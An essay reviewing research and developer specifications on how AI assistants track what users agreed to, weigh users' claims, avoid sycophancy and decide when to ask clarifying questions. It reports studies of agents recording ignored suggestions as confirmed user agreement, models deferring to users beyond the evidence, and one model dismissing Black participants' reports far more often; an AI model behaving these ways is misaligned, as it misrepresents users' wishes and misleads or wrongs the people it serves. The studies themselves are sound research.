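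Assistants can also miss changes that users do report. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran several memory systems on an existing test of whether an assistant gives the latest version of a fact after the user updates it. One of them, MemOS, scored 0.75.

Their main concern was a different error, in which an assistant treats its own suggestion as something the user agreed to. In one of their 160 scenarios, the assistant offers to decline future cold sales pitches without consulting the user. The user accepts in one version of the history and moves on without responding in another. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first version and ask the user in the second. It gets credit only if it does both.

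The highest score across four inexpensive models and six memory set-ups was 23%. Forgetting wasn't the only cause of the low scores, since models with the full conversation history scored 3% to 14%. Chen and colleagues also tested two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, and looked at what the agents had stored. When these agents kept an ignored suggestion, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user 86% to 100% of the time.

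In Clark and Brennan's terms, the agents had presented something and then recorded it as accepted without evidence. A user who skips past a suggestion in a long reply may not have noticed it. In WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, Chen and colleagues found that users didn't take up 24% of the assistant's proposals at all.

Results were much better with a ledger that records who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it, and where it applies. The agent consults the ledger before taking any consequential action. With full conversation histories, this raised one model's score from 6% to 56% and another's from 13% to 49%. An assistant could record its guesses in the same way, storing "probably hasn't pushed the commit (inferred)" instead of "hasn't pushed the commit", so that it doesn't later treat the guess as something the user said.

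### Checking guesses during a conversation

A wrong guess does less damage if the assistant checks it with the user early. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared models with people in the same dialogues and found that the models checked less often and mostly seemed to assume common ground. Training the models on data about which responses people prefer made them check even less. This somewhat supports the idea that training discourages questions, at least for models of that time.

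Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied real conversations from WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Chat. Users asked for or offered clarification in 6% of their turns, and the models did so in 2%. Users also asked follow-up questions about sixteen times as often as the models did. The gap in clarification reflects less badly on the models given that people who played the assistant in a third dataset also clarified in only 2% of their turns.

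However, the human assistants seem to have needed fewer corrections. People corrected a misunderstanding in 3% of their turns with a human assistant and 18% with a model. The models gave more than the user asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. The tasks differed between datasets, so these comparisons are rough.

Misunderstandings also tended to come in runs. In WildChat, the chance that a user was trying to fix a misunderstanding was 12% at the start of a conversation, but 30% right after a previous attempt. This may be partly because some tasks are difficult throughout, but it suggests that checking early could avoid several corrections.

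Shaikh and colleagues then built a test from 1,740 opening messages, some of which needed a clarifying or follow-up question. Models from 2024 and early 2025 averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from random choice. They did almost perfectly on messages that needed no question, but responded appropriately to only about 2% of the others. A small model scored 54% when a second model predicted from the opening message whether there would be trouble and told it what kind of question to ask. However, this method had an advantage because the researchers had used similar predictions to choose the test messages.

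People don't ask about every ambiguity either. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 conversations from the block-building game Minecraft, in which an "architect" tells a "builder" what to make. The builders hardly ever asked about phrases that could refer to more than one thing, such as "the previous one", but they did ask about details the architect had left out, as in "what color blocks?"

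Llama 3.3 70B asked relevant questions about five of the 16 ambiguous references to objects in the game, while the human builders asked about none. But the models had been prompted to ask a question whenever an instruction might be unclear, which probably explains part of the difference.

Human builders also checked their understanding in a way that Madge and colleagues didn't see in the models. They often placed the blocks where they thought the architect wanted them, then asked, "like that?" One builder who guessed wrongly about "the previous one" had to redo the work, but blocks are easy to move. An assistant can similarly draft an email based on its best guess about what the user wants and show it to them before sending it.

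## How far to believe what users say about their own situation

When an assistant shows a user a draft or asks a question, it usually can't check the user's reply. The user may say that the tent sleeps two, that the commit never left the laptop, or that the finance director does approve dinners verbally. Philosophers call anything people learn by being told "testimony", and they disagree about what entitles a hearer to believe it.

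### Two views of testimony

David Hume thought that no kind of reasoning was "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony, as Gelfert notes in *Testimony* (2018). But he held that people should trust testimony only because experience has shown them that reports usually match the facts. Philosophers who agree are called reductionists, because they reduce trust in a speaker to perception, memory and inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, they hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, that those reasons can't themselves rest on testimony, and that nothing the hearer knows may count decisively against the report.

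The best argument for this view is that anything weaker allows gullibility. Elizabeth Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, calls the opposing view "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". Anyone who speaks a language knows that people sometimes say things that aren't true, and it would be irresponsible to form beliefs as if one didn't know that. A reader may have no particular reason to doubt an anonymous blog post, but that hardly seems enough to make believing it reasonable.

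Elizabeth Fricker asks hearers only for evidence about this speaker on this occasion, such as a track record of claims the hearer has confirmed. She thinks it would be hopeless to ask for proof that people in general tell the truth, since children acquire language and their whole picture of the world by trusting adults. The evidence has to concern the speaker rather than the claim itself. If a hearer believes a friend about a train time only because the hearer has already looked it up, the hearer hasn't learned the time from the friend.

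An assistant in a new chat struggles to meet this standard. It can't see the user's face, has no record of their past accuracy, and can't ask a colleague whether they tend to exaggerate. Nearly everything a language model has learned also comes from text that people wrote, so apart from what it finds by running code or reading a file, it has few grounds for belief that don't rest on testimony. A strict reductionist assistant would therefore believe almost nobody, while a less strict one could draw on general knowledge of what people in a given position tend to get right, even though it learned that second-hand.

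Thomas Reid, C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge took the opposite view, that a hearer may believe what people say unless there is reason for doubt. Coady argues that checking would never end. To confirm what Alice said, a hearer might rely on Bill, and to confirm that Bill is reliable they might rely on someone else, and nobody has time to check more than a small part of history or medicine personally. Since people do know things about history and medicine, their knowledge can't depend on such checks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the case of a traveller in an unfamiliar country who asks a stranger the way to a hotel. The traveller knows almost nothing about the stranger, or about how honest people in that country are, but it seems fine to believe the directions.

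Burge compared testimony with eyesight, which people can learn from without first proving that it works. Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, explains that for Burge this entitlement comes from the reliability of a competence in normal conditions, not from anyone's ability to demonstrate it. Burge later gave up the more surprising claim that some beliefs gained from testimony can be justified independently of experience, but the entitlement to accept what people say never depended on that claim.

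How far an AI should believe users depends largely on whether a chat counts as normal conditions for trusting what people say. The stranger in the street has little reason to lie about a hotel, but some users test the assistant, play a character, or invent circumstances to get an answer it would otherwise withhold, and they face no consequences if caught. This is probably rare when people ask about tents and more common when they ask for something the assistant might refuse. The assistant can spot a contradiction, but it has fewer ways to notice a reason for doubt than someone who can hear hesitation.

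Language models differ in how they treat a speaker they know nothing about. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) gave models a game with two urns, one containing mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. The model sees a chip from one urn, and another participant then reports the colour of a second chip from the same urn. These reports are true 80% of the time, but the model has to guess that figure. If it guesses 50%, the report is no evidence of which urn it is, because a report of "red" would be equally likely from either.

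In one session, GPT-5.6 Luna cited "no independent information about their honesty" and chose 50%. In another, Claude Opus 5 also noted that it had no track record for the participant, but it saw no reason to discount their word and chose 90%. If the urns are three-quarters one colour and the model starts at even odds, a report of "red" should raise the probability of the red urn to 65%. Opus's figure raises it to 70%, while Luna's leaves it at 50%. In this case, Opus's reasoning, which resembles Reid's, came closer to 65% than Luna's, which resembles Elizabeth Fricker's. Arnold and colleagues doubt that the stated reasons produced the numbers, though, because the same justification accompanied values from 50% to 100%.

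### First-person authority and its limits

Users are most believable when they report what they think or want. Donald Davidson, in *First Person Authority* (1984), traced the authority of such reports to the way people understand one another. A hearer has to work out both what a speaker's words mean and what the speaker believes, and could get either wrong. Speakers don't have to interpret their own words this way. If a user says, "I want the quieter flat," the assistant may misjudge what they count as quiet, but the user can hardly make the same mistake. Davidson treated this as a presumption that speakers are right, which allows for exceptions.

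Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) argues that when people are asked what they believe or want, they often answer by making up their minds. Someone asked whether they believe it will rain thinks about the clouds, not about themselves. Likewise, a tenant asked whether they want to move thinks about the flat and the rent, and in doing so settles what they want. An assistant that tells the tenant, "Your earlier messages suggest you'd rather stay," may be right about the messages, but the tenant is still entitled to decide otherwise.

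This authority doesn't extend to why people do things. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair furthest to the right almost four times as often as the one furthest to the left. None of them mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour with the same general theories an onlooker would use. These theories may well be right, but a user who says "I only procrastinate because I'm a perfectionist" may have no better evidence for the cause than a friend would.

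Eric Schwitzgebel went further in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), arguing that people make large mistakes even about their current experience. Many think they see a wide scene in clear detail, until they hold a playing card off to one side and find they can't tell what it is. Somebody may also sincerely deny being angry while their spouse sees it in their face. Schwitzgebel's examples are mostly subtle, and they do little to undermine a report of strong pain. They suggest that an assistant should trust "it hurts" more than "I'm not stressed about it".

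### From sensations to credentials

Suppose a tenant writes: "I'm freezing, and I want to fix this without moving out. The bedroom radiator is hot at the bottom and cold at the top. The boiler's too old to cope. My landlord won't replace it because he wants me gone. I'm a heating engineer, by the way." The message contains several kinds of claim, which call for different levels of trust. One objection to the broadest form of reductionism is that it treats all testimony alike, even though the same friends can be very reliable about which music they like and much less so about politics.

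The assistant should accept that the tenant feels cold and wants to stay. A thermometer reading wouldn't disprove the feeling, and if the tenant later decides to move, that wouldn't mean they were wrong about what they wanted today.

The tenant's observations about the radiator deserve nearly as much trust. Anyone can feel which end is hot, though people sometimes misremember, check the wrong radiator, or touch it before it has warmed up. Observations are more reliable when they are recent, simple and first-hand. The tenant's statement that the valve is open is a bit less reliable, because it depends on knowing which way the valve turns.

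The tenant's explanation is weaker than their observation. A radiator that is hot at the bottom and cold at the top usually has trapped air in it, which the tenant can let out with a small key. An assistant that believes the observation therefore has reason to doubt the explanation. The tenant still has some advantage in explaining the problem because they live with the radiator. If they add that it began the day the boiler was serviced, that could be an important clue.

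The claim about the landlord combines an observation with a guess about his motives. The tenant may know that he hasn't answered three emails, but they don't know why, and an annoyed tenant isn't a neutral judge of his reasons. He could be ill or short of money, or he might want the tenant gone. The assistant can help write a fourth email without knowing which explanation is right.

The last claim, that the tenant is a heating engineer, doesn't fit neatly below the others, because the tenant knows whether it is true and the doubt is about their honesty. People rarely gain anything by lying about a cold radiator, but claiming a credential can change what an assistant is willing to say, and the assistant can't confirm the claim from the conversation.

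### How far one report should move a belief

This ranking gives an order but no amounts. Suppose a user who runs a photo-sharing site says that their server cuts off every upload after ten seconds. That would be an unusual setting, and the assistant initially gives it a 5% chance. Say that 80% of users who have the setting would report it, and that 2% of those who lack it would report it by mistake, perhaps after reading the wrong line of a configuration file. By Bayes' theorem,

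P(setting | report) = (0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.04 / 0.059 ≈ 0.68

The user's report raises the probability from 5% to about 68%, because it is 40 times as likely to come from a user who has the setting as from one who doesn't. The calculation also separates the evidence the hearer already had (the 5%) from what the speaker adds (the factor of 40), a distinction Elizabeth Fricker insisted on.

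The result depends heavily on the rate of mistakes. If 10% of users without the setting reported it, the same report would raise the probability only to 30%. An assistant rarely knows this rate, but it may know how easy the mistake is to make. For example, servers often have several time limits with similar names, so there is reason to doubt a setting that a user reports from memory.

Now suppose the assistant mentions that the setting is unusual, and the user replies, "I know what my own server does." People who misread a file tend to be about as sure of themselves as people who read it correctly. If 90% of users who are right would insist like this, and 80% of those who are wrong, the probability that the user is right rises from 68% to 70%. If the user instead pastes the line from the file, and 90% of users who have the setting would paste such a line but only 1% of those who don't, the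 probability rises above 99%.

Updating on a user's report is different from sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user more than the evidence supports, counting the report itself as evidence. An assistant that raises its estimate that the setting exists from 5% to 68% because of the user's report is right to do so. If it then goes to 95% because the user sounds annoyed, it is being sycophantic, even if the setting turns out to exist. An assistant that stays at 5% gives the report too little weight. The assistant should also assess the user's conclusion separately from the report. If the uploads fail after three seconds, a ten-second limit can't be the cause, however well the user knows the server.

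OpenAI's *Model Spec* says that for objective questions, the factual content of an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question. So the assistant should explain how time limits affect uploads in the same way to a user who asks neutrally and to one who declares that the limits make no difference. The rule doesn't cover a user's report that the limit is ten seconds, because the report adds a fact. Some wording falls in between, such as "I think it's ten seconds" and "I've just checked, it's ten seconds." Both make the same claim, but the second should count for more.

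### Measuring sycophancy against the evidence

Many tests of sycophancy count how often a model changes its answer after a user disagrees, so they can count a reasonable change of mind as a fault. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, used Bayes' theorem instead. They asked a model how likely an outcome was, and how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome did or didn't happen. From these answers they calculated the probability the model should give the outcome after seeing the evidence, and compared that with the probability it actually gave. They then added an opinion to the prompt, either from a named third party or from the user.

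Starting from even odds, the user's opinion would on average move GPT-4o mini to about 60%, but a third party's opinion would move it to 58%. Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, would move to about 63% with the user's opinion and slightly below 50% with the third party's. By this measure, GPT-4o mini mostly treated opinions as evidence, whoever held them, while Llama responded almost entirely to the user. The user's opinion generally increased the error when a model had overreacted to the evidence. When the model had underreacted, the opinion moved it closer to the right figure, though for a bad reason.

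Atwell and colleagues treat giving the user's opinion any more weight than a third party's as sycophancy. That makes sense for their tasks, which included predicting how a negotiation would end and judging whether an act was moral. It would be a mistake in the server example, because the user has seen the configuration and a random third party hasn't.

The Pander Score avoids this problem by leaving local knowledge out. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, chose 349 claims about the world on which users were unlikely to have evidence that a model lacked, and removed prompts that seemed to offer any. Other models then estimated how much confidence each prompt and each reply expressed. The score is 100 times the slope β in

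logit(reply) = α + β × logit(prompt)

where the logit of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), and α allows for how plausible each claim is to begin with. A score of zero means that the reply doesn't follow the user's view at all.

In conversation, leading models' deference scores ranged from about 0 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2. If a model would otherwise be undecided and the user sounds 90% sure, a score of 28 means the reply sounds about 65% sure. When users assigned a task that took the claim for granted, scores were much higher, from 17 to 70, with Claude Fable 5 at 19. At 70, the same reply would sound 82% sure. These numbers are rough, because conversational scores differed by 8 to 22 points depending on which model had written the prompts. But every model deferred more when given a task, which is worrying for assistants that mostly carry out tasks.

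Reducing sycophancy can also make models worse at accepting good evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how often small open models abandoned a correct answer when a user merely objected, and how often they corrected a wrong one after seeing a reference note. They then trained the models to resist objections. On a set of fact-checking questions, this reduced Llama 3.1 8B's rate of unjustified changes by 33 percentage points, but also reduced its rate of justified corrections by 54. Training models to both resist mere objections and accept evidence helped, but did not remove the conflict between the two goals.

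Before any of this training, the models gave a note less weight when the user stated it as their own claim. They corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong answers after "Here is a reference note", and 40% to 56% after "I think" followed by the same text. Part of the difference may be reasonable, since "I think" signals some doubt.

Newer models show a similar link. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models suggested answers that contradicted their first answers. Half of the suggestions were correct and half were wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the suggestions that came from users and 27% of those that came from an expert, a textbook or another apparently reliable source. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Some of Opus's resistance to users was therefore a general reluctance to change its answers.

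Shapira and colleagues also told models that only a private grader would see the answer, and the models followed users' mistakes about as often as before. That counts against the idea that models give in to please whoever is reading, although training that rewarded agreement could have left a habit that persists when the user won't see the answer. When the researchers set 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy to zero in two small open models, the models also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources.

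The user with the unusual server could easily suffer from this. A company that trains its assistant to resist unsupported claims may also teach it to ignore the ten-second limit, and none of these tests would show it, because their questions don't involve anything the user has special knowledge of. A better test would include both accurate and mistaken reports about real configuration files, so that researchers could compare how much a model trusts these reports with how often they are true.

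### Believing too little

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker argued that disbelieving someone can wrong them. She calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than they deserve. One of her main examples is Tom Robinson in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a Black man whose truthful evidence an all-white jury won't believe. *Norms of Credibility* (2018) quotes her view that a hearer must match the credibility they give a speaker "to the evidence that he is offering the truth".

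In the server example, an assistant would break this norm if it assumed, without evidence, that users who write in a certain dialect misread files 10% of the time instead of 2%. It would then give the same report a 30% chance of being true instead of 68%. It might do this without saying anything disrespectful, and a user who sees only their own conversation couldn't tell.

Philosophers writing about AI and testimonial injustice have often focused on what AI says. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024), for instance, warns that people may trust a system's output over marginalised people's accounts of their own lives. Some have considered AI as the hearer. The review *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* reports Laacke's argument that biased systems could devalue what certain users tell them. *Epistemic Injustice and Illness* argues that negative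 stereotypes already lead health professionals to see ill people as less credible, so these users may be especially exposed.

Arnold and colleagues measured this directly in the urn game by varying how the prompt described the participant while keeping the chips and reports the same. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Luna treated the report as worthless in 13% of sessions when the prompt gave no description, 17% when it described a white schoolboy and 77% when it described a Black schoolboy. Across several descriptions, the rates were 9% for white participants and 46% for Black participants. When Luna did judge reliability, it rated Black participants slightly higher than white ones, so an audit of those ratings alone would have found no bias against Black participants.

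Arnold and colleagues attribute this to training that discourages models from using race in judgments. Luna often wrote that it was ignoring the participant's race, but then it ignored the report too. If they are right, the cause is an attempt to correct for prejudice. That is not quite the case Miranda Fricker had in mind, but the speaker still loses credibility. Not all models showed this pattern. Opus 5 never dismissed a report, and the larger GPT-5.6 Terra dismissed reports from white participants slightly more often than reports from Black participants.

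Warning the model in the prompt that participants' reports weren't always accurate made matters worse. Luna at low effort then dismissed 72% of Black participants, up from 34%, and 37% of white participants, up from 13%. Feedback after each round on whether the report had been true worked better, raising Luna's trust from 51% to 76% over twelve rounds, close to the correct 80%. An assistant seldom gets such feedback about a user. It might get some from a programmer whose statements it can test by running the code, but very little from the tenant.

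### Claims that unlock something

How far to believe a claimed credential depends on what the assistant would do differently for someone who has it. Say that 1% of people asking about boilers are heating engineers, and that half of these mention it. If the claim changes only the vocabulary of the answer, hardly anyone has a reason to make it up. If one in a thousand non-engineers makes it falsely, the claim is true about 83% of the time. Suppose people then learn that engineers get instructions for overriding a safety cut-out that other users don't. If 2% of non-engineers now make the claim, and engineers mention their job as often as before, it is true only about 20% of the time.

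So the assistant can reasonably take the tenant's word when choosing technical terms, and still decline to rely on it for the cut-out. Even a genuine engineer could be wrong about the boiler, since the credential is evidence of general skill, not of a correct diagnosis of this fault. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) cites a finding that models adopt a self-declared expert's wrong answer more often in international law than in elementary mathematics. Leaning more on experts where one knows less is sensible, but a false claim of expertise can do the most damage in those areas. Shapira and colleagues deliberately leave open how much weight the claim should get.

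*System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), which contains the standing instructions Anthropic gave its Claude model for its chat apps on 1 September 2026, reflects some of this reasoning. The instructions note that Claude's knowledge of a situation comes from the user and that Claude cannot check it. Claude should therefore avoid claims about anyone's mental state, including the user's, and should not speculate about other people's motives unless the user specifically asks. In the tenant's case, Claude could help with the repairs without agreeing that the landlord wants them gone. The instructions also treat feelings differently from explanations. If a user seems to be losing touch with reality, Claude may validate their emotions but not their false beliefs.

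Anthropic generally wants Claude to assume that a user is a capable adult, but to be more cautious when a claim would remove a restriction. If someone asks for the full text of a poem and says it is old enough to be out of copyright, Claude relies on what it knows about the poem's date rather than on the user's word. Claude is also wary when a user's message includes text attributed to Anthropic, especially if following that text would mean acting against its values.

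With OpenAI's models, the software that runs a conversation labels each message as coming from the developer or the user, and this label determines how much authority its instructions have. A user who writes "I'm the developer of this app" may be telling the truth, but the message still has only a user's authority, so the model doesn't need to decide whether to believe the claim. It does need to decide whether to believe the tenant who claims to be a heating engineer, because no label covers that.

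## Choosing between asking, assuming and answering

The programmer who wants to undo their last commit hasn't said whether they pushed it. An assistant could ask, or it could assume the more likely case and spare them the question. A simple rule from decision theory is to ask if the value of the information is greater than the burden of the question.

### The value of an answer

The value of information is how much better the expected outcome becomes if the assistant learns a fact before it decides. Let a stand for an action the assistant could take, r for the user's reply, and U(a) for how well the action turns out for the user. Then

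Value = average over r of [max over a of E(U(a) | r)] − max over a of E(U(a))

The first term is what the assistant can expect if it hears the reply and then chooses the best action. The second is what it can expect from the best action available now. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) starts from this formula to train an assistant to ask better questions.

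Suppose there is a 70% chance that the programmer hasn't pushed the commit. The bold advice is to erase it, and the cautious advice is to add a reversing commit, which is safe either way but clutters the history. With invented payoffs:

| | Not pushed (70%) | Pushed (30%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the commit | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| Add a reversing commit | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ask, then choose the better of the two | 10 | 4 | 8.2 |

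If the assistant doesn't ask, it should give the cautious advice, which has an expected value of 4. Knowing the user's answer would raise the expected value to 8.2, so the question is worth up to 4.2.

Users sometimes answer wrongly. Beginners, for example, may mix up committing with pushing. If one reply in ten is wrong, the assistant will sometimes tell people to erase commits they have pushed, and its expected payoff falls to

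(0.63 × 10) − (0.03 × 20) + (0.34 × 4) = 7.06

Here 63% of programmers correctly say they haven't pushed, 3% say this incorrectly, and the other 34% say they have pushed and get the cautious advice. Asking the question is now worth about 3.1.

Now suppose the programmer mentions that they made the commit on a plane and haven't been online since, so the chance that they haven't pushed it rises to 98%. Erasing the commit without asking is then worth 9.4 on average. Perfect information would raise that to 9.88, so a reply that was certain to be right would be worth about 0.5. A reply that is wrong one time in ten is worth nothing, because it wouldn't change the best choice. Even if the programmer says they pushed, there is about an 84% chance that they didn't, and with these payoffs erasing is better whenever that chance is above 80%. An assistant that always trusted the reply would average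 9.24, slightly worse than one that never asked.

The value of a question depends on the payoffs as well as on how unsure the assistant is. In this example, a perfectly reliable answer is worth most (4.8) when there is an 80% chance that the programmer hasn't pushed, because the two pieces of advice are then equally good. At 50%, where the assistant is least sure of the fact, the answer is worth only 3. If the penalty for erasing a pushed commit were 200 instead of 20, asking would be worth about 4.1 even with a 98% chance that the programmer hasn't pushed. Measures of uncertainty such as entropy don't include the payoffs, so they can't measure this value on their own.

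The formula can't value a fact the assistant hasn't thought of, such as spoken approval for the £640 dinner. It can also undervalue a question that is useful mainly because it leads to a better one. "Does anyone else work on this code?" may not settle what to do about the commit, but a yes would make it more important to find out about the push.

### The cost of a question

The user has to read a question, think and type a reply, and then wait longer for a proper answer. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026) note in *CLAIM* that unnecessary questions interrupt the conversation and make it worse for the user. If asking about the push lowers the payoff by 1, and the programmer's answer is reliable, the assistant should ask whenever the chance that they haven't pushed is between about 17% and 96%. If asking lowers the payoff by 4, that range shrinks to between 67% and 83%.

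Some questions burden the user much more than others. A programmer who knows what pushing is can answer in a second, while the employee might have to think back over months of meetings or quietly ask a colleague. Questions about health or money can feel intrusive, and a user who gets several in a row may give up.

If the assistant can run commands on the programmer's computer, then instead of asking, it can usually check whether the commit has left the machine. This takes none of the programmer's time and is more reliable than their memory.

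### Developers' instructions

The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) states much the same rule in words. A model should weigh the harm a wrong assumption would do against the inconvenience of asking. It should first look for the missing information in the context, files or the web. If the remaining question is trivial, it should usually state an assumption the user can correct. It should attempt the task and mention what information would improve the result, unless a wrong assumption would do too much harm or the task is too unclear.

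In OpenAI's examples, if a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should assume they mean Rochester, New York, and offer to help if they meant another one. OpenAI considers it a mistake to ask whether they mean New York or Minnesota. But if a user asks who is on the Giants' roster, the model should ask whether they mean the San Francisco baseball team, the New York football team or the Yomiuri Giants in Japan. It doesn't need to ask if its answer covers all three teams, or if it remembers that the user is a San Francisco fan.

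OpenAI doesn't give numbers, but invented ones can explain the difference. Say a question takes the user one unit of effort to answer and a wrong guess takes two, because they have to skim the wrong list and then write back. If 90% of people who ask about Rochester mean the one in New York, guessing takes 0.2 units on average, far less than asking. If 45% of people who ask about the Giants mean the San Francisco team, guessing that team takes 1.1 units, slightly more than asking. With these numbers, the model should guess if it has a better than even chance of being right.

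When a user wants help with a Valentine's card for their husband, OpenAI wants the model to ask what he's like and what tone the user wants. No single guess is likely to be right, and only the user has the information. Asking is also better when a wrong guess could be dangerous. For example, a model that can't read the label on a pill bottle should ask for the name of the medicine instead of guessing that it's ibuprofen.

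In other cases there may be nobody to ask. If a developer asks for code to be translated into JavaScript and wants only code back, the output may go straight into other software. OpenAI prefers a reply written for a common JavaScript environment, with a code comment stating that assumption.

OpenAI applies similar reasoning to agents. If a step is plainly necessary for what the user requested, the agent can say what it will do and go ahead. If the request doesn't clearly imply the step, the agent should get confirmation first. One of OpenAI's examples of a harmful wrong assumption is sending the user's ex a text meant for their spouse.

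Anthropic's instructions of 1 September 2026 favour answering slightly more. Claude should try to address even an ambiguous request before asking a question, so it might draft a card for the husband and then ask about him. This may not conflict with OpenAI's view, since the bad reply in OpenAI's example is a generic card with no question. But drafting first gives the user something to react to, so they don't have to describe what they want from scratch.

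Anthropic tells Claude to check whether a file is attached, because people sometimes mention one and forget to upload it. In one area, requests involving content directed at a child, it tells Claude never to add assumptions of its own that make the request look safer. A wrong guess there could do so much harm that being usually right isn't enough.

OpenAI published a new *Model Spec* on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. A new subsection covers how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's view of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

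In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions of the spec and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't show a model what to do in difficult cases. The Rochester and Giants examples are more useful because the two questions look so alike.

A capable model might be able to work out such cases from the likely consequences alone. OpenAI has argued that specific guidance is still worthwhile because it saves effort and makes a model treat similar requests more consistently. Users would probably be confused if an assistant guessed which Rochester they meant one day and asked the next.

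### Do models follow these instructions?

Researchers have mostly tested how closely models follow their developers' documents as a whole. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) took 118 statements from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, generated 20 test prompts for each, and used each company's own models to judge whether its models' replies complied. Anthropic's models complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%.

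These scores partly measure how the companies worded their rules. The judges marked several models down for explaining how to perform CPR in an emergency, because OpenAI's wording at the time called for a disclaimer and generic advice. The models were also much older than today's, and the newest included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

OpenAI's own later tests, reported in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), found that compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The grader was GPT-5 Thinking, which may have favoured its own replies. The 596 prompts cover 225 rules, fewer than three per rule on average, and don't test agents, for which a wrong assumption can do the most harm.

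A model could do well on either test and still handle missing facts badly, since most of the rules are about other things. A model that never asked questions would get the Rochester example right and the Giants and Valentine examples wrong. Never asking was probably the more common failure in older models, since the ones Su and Cardie tested hardly ever asked.

### Arguments for asking first and for answering first

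The main argument for asking first is that users can't correct an assumption they don't know about, as when the assistant simply tells the employee to report the manager.

A question can also show users which facts matter. Pranav M R and colleagues had people describe a picture so that an AI could recreate it. Although the participants could look at the picture the whole time, they left out details that they provided when asked the right questions.

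Without details about the user, an assistant falls back on its own defaults, and irrelevant things may sway it. Pranav M R and colleagues cite a study of AI agents choosing between products with the same price and rating. Nudges strongly influenced many of the models, but this effect mostly disappeared when the models had an explicit profile of the user. Pranav M R and colleagues also argue that asking questions lets people make decisions that the assistant would otherwise make for them.

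One argument for answering first is that everyone who gets a question has to spend time answering it, but it helps only those for whom the assistant would have guessed wrong. Many people also find it easier to react to a draft than to describe what they want. Someone who can't say whether a Valentine's card should be sweet or funny may know as soon as they read a draft.

The assistant's questions may also be repetitive or irrelevant, as GPT-5.4's often were when Dutta and colleagues told it to ask. A user who leaves after being asked a question doesn't get even a partial answer.

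Much of this disagreement comes down to whether the user would notice a wrong guess in time. A baseball fan who gets a list of football players will notice at once. The programmer may not find out that erasing the commit was a mistake until a colleague complains, and the employee may never find out.

Even a small chance that the user won't notice a wrong guess matters. Suppose again that a question does 1 unit of harm, and that a wrong guess does 2 if the user notices it but 50 if they don't. If users notice 95% of wrong guesses, the average wrong guess does 4.4 units of harm. The assistant should then guess only if it is at least 77% sure, instead of the 50% that would be enough if users noticed every wrong guess. So answering first makes sense for most drafts and lookups, where mistakes are visible and easy to fix, but is riskier for advice that the user will act on and can't easily check.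 The assistant can also ask a question alongside a draft, or give advice that covers both cases.

### When to ask during a long task

An agent that asks a question at the start of a task can waste the user's time if the answer is in a file it hasn't opened yet. But if it waits, it may build on a wrong guess. For instance, it might spend thirty steps on a quarterly report before realising that the user meant the company's financial quarters, not calendar ones.

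The researchers behind *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* propose a limit on what an answer is worth at time t:

Value(t) ≤ Value(0) × (1 − C(t))

Here C(t) is the fraction of the agent's steps so far that depend on the missing fact. If an answer would have been worth 4.2 at the start and 60% of the steps depend on that fact, the answer is now worth at most about 1.7. This assumes the agent can't undo those steps, which is true of sending an email but not of drafting one.

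To measure the effect of timing, they used 84 incomplete versions of tasks in over 6,000 runs with four models. The agents received the missing fact at a set point, in a message written as if the user had just remembered it, and couldn't ask questions. The table shows the results when the missing fact was the goal of the task. Each figure is the average chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

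| Tasks | Complete request | Told at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas (using online tools) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
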